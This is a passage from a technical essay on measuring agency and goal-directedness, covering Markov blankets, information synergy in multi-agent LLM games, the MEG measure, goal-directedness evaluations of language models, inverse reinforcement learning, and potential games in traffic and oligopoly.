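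It isn't clear how common Markov blankets are. According to *One person's modus ponens* (2022), essentially all systems have a blanket as the number of dimensions grows, if we allow "soft" blankets that let some influence through. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) disputes the assumption that a blanket arises whenever the inside and the outside have no direct connection. Part of the trouble is that different works use definitions of a blanket that aren't equivalent, as Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) show in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*. If almost everything has a soft blanket, we learn very little about a marketplace by finding one around it.

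### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the boundary is only one of several choices an observer has to make. They start from four conditions for agency, based on the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They then argue that nobody can check any of these without a prior commitment:

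- **Boundary:** a stick can count as part of the person who is using it or as part of the surroundings.
- **Source of action:** causal criteria for locating decisions give different answers depending on which variables the model includes.
- **Goal:** one can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as wanting 20 degrees.
- **Adaptation:** a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

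Abel and colleagues call the four commitments together a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition and proof to later work. Speed in physics also depends on a reference frame, but physicists have a formula for converting it from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues offer no such formula for agency. They also give no rule for choosing a frame, although they suggest that predictive power could be one.

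Even if they are right, much remains objective. Once two observers have fixed the variables, the time scale and the boundary, the information measures are a matter of calculation. A frame can also lead to false predictions. The observer who checks the copying programs every second day might conclude that they are independent. But if someone changes one program's price on a day in between, the other program's price will be different at the next check. The observer who treats the pair as one system and looks every day will have predicted this. That observer has a better model of the market, though neither has found its one true boundary.

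### Information that only the whole carries

The parts inside a boundary may work as a unit or may just be grouped together. One way to tell is to check for synergy, which is information that the parts carry jointly but that none of them carries alone.

The standard example is exclusive-or, the logic of a staircase light with a switch at each end. The light is on if exactly one switch is up. Suppose each switch is up or down independently with equal probability. Seeing either switch alone gives 0 bits about whether the light is on, but seeing both gives 1 bit. By contrast, two accurate thermometers on the same wall give redundant information, because reading the second adds nothing to the first.

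Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, divides what two sources X and Y reveal about a target Z into four amounts:

I(X, Y; Z) = redundancy + unique to X + unique to Y + synergy

Redundancy plus X's unique information must equal I(X; Z), and the same goes for Y. That makes three equations with four unknowns, so one of the unknowns, usually redundancy, needs a separate definition. Krakauer and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about the right one. The disagreement doesn't affect the staircase light example, because neither switch alone gives any information about the light, so redundancy is zero. In these terms, organismal individuality is the system's unique information plus its redundancy with the surroundings, and colonial individuality is the system's unique information plus its synergy with the surroundings.

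### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used these ideas to test when a group of AI agents is more than a collection of individuals. In the main experiment, ten agents running GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

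Agents who all reason alike get stuck in this game. Suppose the target is 137 and all ten agents use binary search, always guessing the middle of the remaining range. They all guess 25, then 12, 18, 15, 13 and 14. The last two guesses total 130 and 140, and the group can't reach 137 if everyone guesses the same number. They would succeed if three agents guessed 13 and seven guessed 14, but nobody tells them who should guess which number.

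Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended binary search. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt also instructed each agent to think about what the other agents might guess and to complement them.

To measure coordination, Riedl expressed each guess as its distance from an equal share of the target. Call agent k's figure in one round Xₖ, the group's total error in that round V, and its error in the next round V′. The macro criterion is

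S = I(V; V′) − Σₖ I(Xₖ; V′)

where the sum runs over all ten agents. A positive value means that the group's error predicts the next error better than the agents' separate contributions added together. The criterion heavily penalises redundancy. If all ten agents swung together between too high and too low, the error would carry 1 bit about the next error, but so would each agent, and S would be 1 − 10 = −9 bits.

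The triplet measure asks how much three agents jointly reveal about the next error, and how much of that goes beyond the best pair among them:

I₃ = I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ; V′)

G₃ = I₃ − max[I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ; V′), I(Xᵢ, Xₖ; V′), I(Xⱼ, Xₖ; V′)]

Riedl took the median over all 120 possible triplets in a group. Another test used partial information decomposition to measure synergy, the information about two agents' next guesses that comes only from combining their current guesses.

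Short records distort all these figures. Mutual information cannot be negative, so chance patterns in a small sample can only push an estimate up from zero. This tends to make I₃, G₃ and the pairwise synergy too high, but S too low, because S is one such estimate minus ten others. A standard approximation shows that, with guesses and errors sorted into two bins each, as in Riedl's analysis, three agents' guesses will appear to carry about a quarter of a bit about the error over 20 rounds even if they are unrelated to it. Riedl therefore compared each group with shuffled versions of its own data. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which destroys any stable roles but leaves the total unchanged. Another reorders the rounds in short blocks to break links over time. To correct the estimates, Riedl removed time trends and subtracted the median of the shuffled results.

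| | Plain | Persona | Think about others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Macro criterion above zero after correction | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Triplet information I₃ above zero after correction | No (p = 0.974) | No (p = 0.846) | Yes (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |
| Gain over the best pair, G₃ | Slightly positive (p = 0.026) | About 0 | About 0 |

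Only the prompt to think about the other agents produced triplet information above zero, meaning that the guesses of three agents helped predict where the total would go next. But the best pair carried nearly all of that information, so the result is evidence of alignment and not of a pattern that requires all three agents. Riedl suggests that the agents coordinated through the feedback they all received. In a separate statistical model, agents also differed from one another more consistently when they had personas, and most consistently when they were also prompted to think about the others.

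The evidence for synergy is weaker than the small p-values make it appear. On the macro criterion, only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, yet the pooled test over all groups was highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶). This can happen if most groups lean slightly in the same direction, but a small bias left after the comparison with shuffled data could produce the same pattern.

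The pairwise test has a different problem, which is that it can find synergy between agents who have no connection. If two agents ignore each other but have equally strong habits, each one's guess carries c bits about its own next guess, and together they carry 2c bits about the pair's next guesses. Both definitions of redundancy that Riedl uses count c of these bits as shared, which leaves c bits of apparent synergy. Shuffled data can correct for this only if the shuffle preserves each agent's habits. Riedl's main text describes a time shuffle that does so, but the appendix describes one that reorders blocks of rounds for all agents at once, which also partly breaks up the habits. When Riedl used three bins and subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that only do binary search, the synergy remained significant only in the groups whose agents had to think about the others (p = 0.025).

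None of the prompts significantly changed how often groups found the target. Riedl also tested whether synergy and redundancy predicted success, measuring both over only the first ten rounds because groups that take longer have more time to develop them. Neither predicted success on its own, but their interaction did (0.24 on the log-odds scale, p = 0.014), which fits the idea that a group needs both a shared direction and different contributions. Riedl also tested whether the third prompt improved success by raising synergy, but the result was just short of significance (p = 0.053).

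Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models and got mixed results. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, solved the task in at most 14% of games under any prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 60% to 75% of games, yet its pooled result on the macro criterion was not significant (p = 0.662). Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in circles, failing to work out that 8 could be too low and 9 too high because the other agents' guesses were also changing.

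These results come from a single game in which only complementary guesses reliably work, so they don't show whether the same groups would coordinate on anything else. They also don't provide a collective intelligence factor, which requires many different tasks. Riedl did not set out to show that a group beats a single agent, and that would be hard to show in this game, because one agent that chose the total itself could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses.

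Even a perfect measurement of synergy would show only that the parts are coupled. The two switches of the staircase light have as much synergy about the bulb as two switches can have, but the system doesn't pursue a goal. Riedl similarly notes that such structure also arises in simple models of contagion. Mutual information depends on how reliably outcomes occur together, regardless of how they are labelled. Swapping "too high" and "too low" throughout the record of a group's errors would therefore leave S, I₃ and G₃ unchanged. A group that steadily moved away from its target could get the same scores as one that homed in on it.

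## Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Telling whether a group is moving towards its target or away from it requires a hypothesis about what the group is trying to do. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance turns such a hypothesis into predictions. Someone who takes this stance treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. A chess player who can't trace a computer's circuits can still expect it to take an undefended queen. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, which predicts from the laws of physics, and the design stance, which assumes that a thing works as its maker intended. He thinks the intentional stance is justified to the extent that its predictions are good, which suggests comparing a goal hypothesis's predictions with those of an alternative.

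### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system's behaviour. A device description lists how the system responds to each input, and an agent description names the function it optimises. A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, since both descriptions are about equally simple. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is short, while a mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers.

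Let A be the probability that all the agent hypotheses together give to the observed behaviour, and B the probability that all the device hypotheses give to it. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + B)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose each move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. An agent headed for one of the balloons but sometimes made mistakes. The table shows −ln A and −ln B, so a lower number means a better prediction.

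| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The test gave a 92% probability that the random walk was a device, although the walk followed none of the rules. The test can only choose between the hypotheses on its list, and here the device hypotheses fit slightly less badly than the others. In another run, the triangle set off for one balloon and then changed course for another. Fixed-goal agent hypotheses predicted this much worse than device hypotheses did (92.1 against 64.5, where lower is better), but hypotheses that let the agent change its goal predicted it far better (30.3). An observer who considered only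 fixed goals could similarly mistake a firm that changed its strategy halfway through the record for a device.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In their main example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability, and runs one way or the other. The calculation has four steps:

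1. Draw up a causal model. Here the position of the cheese influences the mouse's move, and both determine whether it gets the cheese.
2. Choose which variables count as decisions (the move) and which as targets (getting the cheese), and choose a utility function over the targets.
3. For each level of expected utility that the mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves exactly that level.
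4. Find which of these policies best predicts what the mouse does, and subtract how well pure chance predicts it.

The third step expresses what it means to pursue a goal with a given degree of success and nothing more. A less random policy would build in further assumptions, for instance that the mouse favours its left. With a single decision, the most random policies all have the form

π\*(d | x) = exp(β · E[U | d, x]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, x])

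where x is what the system observes, d is the option it takes, and the sum runs over all its options d′. The number β measures how rational the system is. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. The score is

MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( ln π\*(D | X) − ln(1/n) ) ]

where the maximum is over the policies from step 3, the average E is over what the system with policy π actually does, and the sum is over its decisions D, each with n options. Because the logarithms are natural, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

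Suppose the mouse runs towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and that getting the cheese has utility +1 and missing it −1. The best predictor also assigns probability 0.8 to running towards the cheese, which requires β = ln 2. The average log probability it assigns to the mouse's move is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A predictor that gives each move probability ½ averages ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two options.

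MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the score. Adding a constant to the utility function, or multiplying it by any nonzero number, leaves the score unchanged. A system that chooses at random scores zero, and one that always takes the uniquely best action gets the maximum score, which is the sum of ln n over all decisions. A system also scores zero for any utility function that its decisions cannot affect.

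The first property also covers multiplication by −1, so a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 too. MacDermott and colleagues mention an easy fix, making the score negative when the system does worse than chance. The second property means the maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so a firm observed for a year can score higher than one observed for a week even if both behave the same way.

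The measure was tested on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while gusts of wind push it towards the edge. The goal is worth +10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1. The best policy was computed for goals of one to four squares, and each policy was scored twice, first for the actual utility function and then for the most predictive one that a neural network could find.

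| Squares in the goal | Actual utility function | Utility function found by search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Easier goals mostly score lower because success at them is weaker evidence of goal-directedness. If many routes lead to the goal, the most random successful policy spreads its probability over all of them and gives little to the route the agent took. The small rise from three squares to four is an exception. The second column stays high because the best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so the agent behaves as if those were its only goals. In the first row, the search result scored lower than the true utility function. A perfect search would have scored at least as high, but the algorithm guarantees only a lower bound.

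In a second experiment, the agent departed from the best action a fixed share of the time. When that share was 10%, its score for the actual utility function was only 2.4, and at 50% it was 0.2. The score probably fell so steeply because of where the mistakes happened. The most random policies make minor mistakes more often than serious ones, whereas this agent was as likely to make a mistake next to the cliff as anywhere else.

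### Trying and succeeding

MEG doesn't distinguish a mouse that wants the cheese but has a poor sense of smell from one that smells well but sometimes doesn't try. Both may run towards the cheese 80% of the time. Many standard scores for AI agents have a similar limitation. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats goal-directed behaviour as one of five dimensions for evaluating such agents. For an agent that reaches its destination, one navigation score in the survey divides the length of the shortest path by the length of the path taken. The triangle that took 66 steps instead of 36 would get 0.55. That is a reasonable score for navigation, but according to Orseau and colleagues' test, the triangle was almost certainly heading for the balloon.

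The measure that Everitt and colleagues use for language models does separate the two. Written out in terms of average performance, it is

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random)

In the tower task, the model picks two blocks from a set of blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. It can measure each block any number of times, with an error of around 10%. With four blocks, a random pair is 15 cm tall on average and the tallest pair 17 cm. Suppose one model measures well enough to build towers averaging 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 16.2 cm. It gains 1.2 cm over a random pair out of a possible 1.8 cm, so it scores 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. A model that measures less accurately, and could average at most 16.2 cm, scores 1 if it reaches that average.

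Everitt and colleagues estimated what each model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. They first asked the model to estimate the height of a single block, then used its errors to simulate thousands of towers. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks. Besides the tower task, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and to build such towers while the environment randomly changed some of their moves and interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of these.

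No model built the two equal towers perfectly under these conditions, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their separate skills predicted. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a given arrangement when that was its only task, but it was no better than the others at the whole task, so it scored lower. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower. A prompt telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but the model still performed below its full ability.

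These models are now well over a year old, so the method matters more than the ranking. It assumes that a model does its best on the small tasks, and underestimates the model's abilities if it doesn't. It also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to finish quickly may skip measurements because it is pursuing that goal instead.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internals to find out whether its mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of its surroundings. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate mazes it could see in full. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97% on 7 by 7 grids to 79% on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model responded to the task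 rather than to accidental features of the layout.

Objects that looked like goals distracted the model. When a key opened a door on the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, so the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The hypothesis that its only goal was to reach the exit would not explain this behaviour.

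They then trained a small neural network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The reconstruction was correct for about 70% to 76% of squares and placed the goal within two steps of its true position on average. On this reconstructed map, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right on the map, so some apparent failures of goal-directedness may have been failures of perception.

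That evidence is weaker than it sounds. The model has only four moves to choose from, and often two are equally good, so a map unrelated to how it chooses could make between a quarter and a half of its wrong moves look right. The real maze also predicted the model's moves better overall than the reconstructed map did. When Arghal and colleagues changed the model's internal activity at a single layer, its behaviour didn't change, so they leave open whether the reconstructed map causes the moves.

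### Why behaviour underdetermines goals

Researchers in AI call the task of working out a system's goal from its behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), worked out which utility functions make a given policy optimal. Let R list how much each situation is worth, let P₀ hold the probabilities of moving from one situation to another under the policy, and let Pₐ hold the same probabilities if the system takes action a instead. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

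(P₀ − Pₐ)(I − γP₀)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, says how much the next step counts compared with the present one, and I is the identity matrix. The last two factors give the total future value of each situation under the policy. The inequality therefore means that the system could never gain by doing something else for one step. Many different lists R satisfy it, which is the start of an argument that behaviour alone cannot reveal a goal:

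1. A constant utility function fits every policy.
2. Even if we exclude constants, different utility functions can fit the same policy.
3. Real systems make mistakes, so an observer has to infer the goal and the way the system pursues it at the same time. Any goal whatsoever fits any behaviour if the system pursues it in a suitably odd way.
4. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't single out the right goal.
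5. So an observer who wants to know the goal has to assume something about what the system is likely to want, or about the mistakes it is likely to make.

The second premise covers a harmless case and a serious one. In the harmless case, all the values in R are doubled, which changes only the units. As an example of the serious case, Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that always takes a shortest path to square x in a maze. The agent may care only about x, or it may also care a little about a square y that lies on the way.

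The third and fourth premises come from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), which splits behaviour into a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into actions. Suppose a kettle seller always picks the more profitable price. The seller might want profit and be good at getting it, or want losses and be perfectly bad at getting them. The second explanation reverses both the goal and the planner, which takes only a few more words to describe, so a preference for simplicity hardly distinguishes the two.

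For people the problem is worse, because some absurd explanations of their behaviour are simpler than the sensible one. One is that a person's planner ignores their goal and outputs the observed behaviour. Another is that their only goal is to do exactly what they did. A realistic account would have to describe what people want and all their biases, such as letting an irrelevant number change how much they will pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann cannot prove that every reasonable account is complicated, since nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable", but the long and unsuccessful search for a simple account supports their claim.

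The argument seems correct as far as it goes, and it shows what MEG assumes. MEG gives a constant utility function a score of zero, because every policy achieves the same utility and the most random one is pure chance. MEG also rules out the planner that ignores its goal. But it avoids these cases only by assuming that a system makes mistakes at random, and makes them more often when they lose little utility. If a firm always underestimates delivery times, MEG will count this as noise or as evidence of a different goal. The original score also treats a utility function and its opposite alike, so it can't distinguish the competent seller from the perfectly incompetent one. The signed version can, but only because it assumes that a system usually does better than chance at achieving its goal.

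Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about what others want, and infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. An observer of a market can also use such assumptions, as long as the observer states them explicitly. The observer can then test whether profit-seeking with random mistakes predicts the market's behaviour well, even if there is no way to test whether the market really wants profit.

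### What experiments can recover

Amin and Singh show that an experimenter can resolve much of the ambiguity by choosing the environments in which the agent acts. In the maze, the experimenter could move the walls so that y is no longer on the way to x, and see whether the agent makes a detour to y. If the agent goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, but otherwise prefers x, the experimenter also learns something about how much it values each.

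If the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, a general procedure works in two stages. The first stage finds the best and the worst situation. The experimenter pairs up the situations and lets the agent choose within each pair, which halves the number of candidates each time. In the second stage, the agent chooses between staying in some situation s for certain and a gamble that leads to the worst situation with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter adjusts α until the agent is indifferent, at which point

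R(s) = α · R(worst) + (1 − α) · R(best)

One experiment can test all the situations at once. For 100 situations, about 20 experiments are enough to reach an accuracy of 1% of the range from worst to best.

The procedure recovers everything about the utility function except its units and zero point, and it fails only for an agent that doesn't care about anything. But it assumes that the agent always acts optimally, that its goal stays the same, and that the experimenter controls the consequences of every action and sees what the agent would do in every situation. Arghal and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only put up walls in a maze of 100 squares, where one square is worth 10 and five are worth 1. Even their best attempt to infer these values from a single maze had an error of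 more than 5, so an experimenter needs several mazes.

Much cruder experiments can help if there are only a few hypotheses. For example, the kettle seller's software in the first table matches the rival's price 95% of the time. Suppose the rival charges £20 and £24 equally often. We can then calculate the MEG per decision for two utility functions: the seller's daily profit and a preference for matching the rival's price.

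| Unit cost | What the software does | Score for profit | Score for matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £15 | Matches the rival 95% of the time | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| £19 | Still matches 95% of the time | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| £19 | Charges £24 95% of the time | 0.36 | 0 |

At a unit cost of £15 the two hypotheses are almost tied. Raising the cost to £19 separates them whichever way the software responds. In the last row, the score for profit is below 0.49 because the software errs equally often whether a mistake costs £5 or £31. The experiment rules out the simple preference for matching, but it doesn't prove that the software's goal is profit, since many other utility functions would also predict a move to £24.

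### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

The British management theorist Stafford Beer held that "the purpose of a system is what it does". He was arguing against people who judge an organisation by its declared intentions, and thought it pointless to claim that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the slogan, arguing that, taken literally, it implies that the purpose of a hospital that cures two-thirds of its cancer patients is to cure two-thirds of them, and that the purpose of New York's buses is to emit carbon dioxide.

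Alexander's examples refute the literal slogan, and the measures in this section help to explain why. The hypothesis that the bus operator wants emissions leads to bad predictions, such as that it would keep its engines running all night and turn down electric buses at the same price. The hospital's failures may show only the limits of medicine. If it does everything that its staff and drugs allow, it is fully goal-directed in Everitt and colleagues' sense, even though a third of its patients are not cured. One could check by giving it a better drug, because a hospital whose purpose was to cure only two-thirds of its patients would then have to start turning patients away.

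But Beer was right that declared intentions are poor evidence. A more defensible version of his slogan is that a system's purpose is what it keeps bringing about, as far as it can, when circumstances change. Even this version claims too much if "purpose" implies that somebody wants the result. Road traffic, for example, can settle into a pattern that minimises a quantity no driver cares about.

### Applying the measure to a market or platform

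MacDermott and colleagues suggest using MEG on a content recommender that may be trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown way. The decisions would be the recommendations, and the targets might be measures of what users like a month later. If the targets include the recommendations themselves, any fixed rule can get the maximum score, because some utility function rewards doing exactly what that rule does. If the targets leave out the variable the recommender is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

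The observer doesn't always need to wait for distant results. Suppose recommendations affect next year's revenue only through this month's viewing time. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the recommender must then score at least as high for viewing time as for revenue, as long as the observer considers every possible utility function over each. But the observer can't tell from a high score for viewing time whether the recommender pursues viewing time for its own sake or for the money.

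One also has to know what other policies would have achieved, and one can't learn this from records of past behaviour alone. A platform can find out by giving some users different recommendations, or by using a simulation if it has a good one. In a marketplace, nobody can set every seller's prices for a few weeks, and the number of price combinations grows quickly with the number of sellers. Twenty sellers with two possible prices each have over a million combinations. Treating all their prices as one agent's decisions is a further assumption that needs its own test.

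The most serious difficulty is that MEG describes behaviour only under the conditions observed. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a small initial difference leads them into different situations. The two kettle programs that copy each other's last price are an example. If both start at £24, they stay there and together earn £162 a day, the most any combination of prices can bring. They score the maximum for joint profit, 1.39 nats a day. If both start at £20, they earn £100 a day and score only 0.18. The programs are the same in both cases, and neither takes account of profit. An observer could find this out by setting both prices to £20 for a day. Programs pursuing joint profit would go back up to £24, but these would stay at £20.

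## Systems that optimise something none of their members wants

Road traffic is the standard example of a collective that behaves as if it had an objective none of its members has. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou described drivers choosing between two roads, and *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) works through the modern version. Drivers have to get from a suburb to a railway station. The short road is narrow, so it takes x hours if a share x of the traffic uses it. The long road is wide enough that it always takes 1 hour.

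A driver in a hurry takes the narrow road, because it is never slower than the wide road and is quicker if anyone uses the wide one. So everyone takes the narrow road (x = 1) and spends an hour. If half of them took the wide road instead, they would still spend an hour, but the rest would need only 30 minutes. The average time, x² + (1 − x), would fall to its minimum of 0.75 hours.

Selfish drivers don't minimise that average. They minimise

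x²/2 + (1 − x)

which keeps falling until x = 1. To see where it comes from, imagine that the drivers set off one at a time and each writes down the travel time they find on joining a road. The first driver on the narrow road finds it almost empty and the last finds that it takes x hours, so their times add up to x²/2. Those on the wide road add 1 − x. The sum leaves out the delay that each newcomer causes to drivers already on the road, which is also what a selfish driver leaves out. No driver cares about the sum or needs to know that it exists.

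Fitting one outcome is weak evidence for a formula, so suppose engineers cut the time on the wide road to 0.8 hours. The as-if objective becomes x²/2 + 0.8(1 − x), which is lowest at x = 0.8. Traffic does move there, because both roads then take 0.8 hours and nobody gains by switching. A planner minimising total time would choose x = 0.4.

The two hypotheses are sometimes hard to tell apart. In Pigou's network, *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) compares the total time of selfish drivers with the lowest possible total for different amounts of traffic. The ratio is 1 up to half a unit of traffic, peaks at 4/3 at one unit and then falls back towards 1. Someone who watched the roads only on days with less than half a unit of traffic would see everyone take the narrow road, which is what would happen under either objective.

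The as-if objective can also improve while every member becomes worse off. In Braess's paradox, drivers split evenly between two routes, each with a narrow stretch and a wide one, and every trip takes 1.5 hours. If the city builds a link between the routes that takes no time to cross, every driver uses both narrow stretches and the trip takes 2 hours. Meanwhile the sum of joining times, which is the as-if objective, falls from 1.25 to 1.

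A toll can change a system's objective. Suppose the toll on Pigou's narrow road is worth x hours to each driver, equal to the delay that driver causes the others. Drivers then compare 2x hours on the narrow road, counting the toll, with 1 hour on the other road, and they split evenly. They are as selfish as before, but together they now minimise total travel time.

### Potential games

Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that the same construction works for any number of roads. The sum includes, for each road, the travel time with one car on it, with two cars, and so on up to the number of cars using it. If a driver leaves a road with five cars for one with two, the sum falls by the five-car time on the old road and rises by the three-car time on the new one, which is exactly the change in the driver's own travel time. Every switch that saves a driver time therefore lowers the sum, and the switching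 has to end because there are only finitely many ways to arrange the cars.

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley generalised this in 1996. A game is a potential game if there is a single function P such that, whenever one player i changes from action a to action a′ and the others (written a₋ᵢ) stay put,

uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ) = P(a′, a₋ᵢ) − P(a, a₋ᵢ)

where uᵢ is player i's payoff. Many games have no such function. Roughgarden describes a small network with two players, one of whom has twice as much traffic as the other. Wherever they start, at least one of them can do better by moving, and their best replies lead them round in a circle. No function can rise at every step of a circle.

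The kettle sellers with a unit cost of £15, who can each charge £20 or £24, do have a potential. If we set P to 0 when both charge £20, it is −23 when their prices differ and −12 when both charge £24. P is highest when both charge £20 and earn £100 a day between them, although they would earn £162 if both charged £24. Both charging £24 is still an equilibrium, because a seller who cut its price alone would lose £11 a day.

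A monopolist maximises profit, and a perfectly competitive industry behaves as if it maximised social welfare. Slade (1994), in *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, asked whether a few firms that compete strategically also behave as if they maximised something. Slade derived the conditions under which the firms' equilibrium is indistinguishable from the solution to a single optimisation problem. Slade called the function that the firms then seem to maximise "fictitious".

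Suppose two firms make q₁ and q₂ thousand kettles, and each kettle earns a margin of £30 − q₁ − q₂. Their potential is

P = 30(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂

which is highest when each makes 10 thousand. When the firms make equal amounts, P is exactly halfway between their joint profit and social welfare, which also counts the benefit to buyers. Neither firm has any interest in that average. If the unit cost rises by £6, their total output falls from 20 to 16 thousand. Firms that colluded to maximise joint profit would go from 15 to 12, and an industry that maximised welfare would go from 30 to 24.

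Slade also proved that an equilibrium is generically unstable if it is not a maximum of the fictitious function, so firms are unlikely to stay there for long.

### What routing apps change

An app that tells each driver the quickest route doesn't change the as-if objective. It helps drivers reach the equilibrium sooner, and in Pigou's example they would all still take the narrow road. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) simulated traffic in the village of Schattdorf and rerouted 0, 5, 10 or 15% of vehicles every six minutes. Nitrogen dioxide near homes fell when the share rose from 0 to 5% but fell no further at higher shares, because few of the remaining vehicles had a faster route to switch to. Traffic close to equilibrium should behave like this, although the result comes from a single run.

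In another simulation, *Routing Around the Queue* (2026), the alternative was a bypass 6% longer than the direct road. In light traffic, rerouting had no effect distinguishable from noise. In heavy traffic, queues raised the time on the direct road from 161 to 339 seconds, and rerouting measurably helped the fleet as a whole. Some vehicles switched back and forth between the routes until the designers locked the vehicles' decisions. Rosenthal's argument assumes that drivers switch one at a time. If thousands of phones recommend the same empty road at once, the road fills and the next update sends everyone back.

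What the app minimises also matters. Some apps can look for the route that uses the least fuel, but a route that saves one driver fuel may slow down others. *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (2026) cites a study in which wider use of such routing could raise emissions in some cities and lower them in others.

An app could also coordinate drivers. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) simulated this for New York City and found much less congestion at the worst spots than with a standard shortest-path algorithm. It is unclear how much of the gain required coordination, because the comparison wasn't with drivers who had settled into an equilibrium. In Pigou's example, an app would have to steer half of all drivers to reach the best split, and send all of them down the wide road. Their trip would take an hour while everyone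 else's took 30 minutes, so they would have a good reason to stop using the app. All these results come from simulations, so they don't show how much apps have changed real traffic.

### When a market behaves like one consumer

Economists often model all the buyers in an economy as one "representative consumer". The economist W. M. Gorman worked out when this is exactly right for every possible distribution of income. An Engel curve shows how much of a good a person buys at each level of income. As Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) state Gorman's condition, total demand depends only on prices and total income if and only if everyone's Engel curves are straight lines with a common slope. Person i then buys

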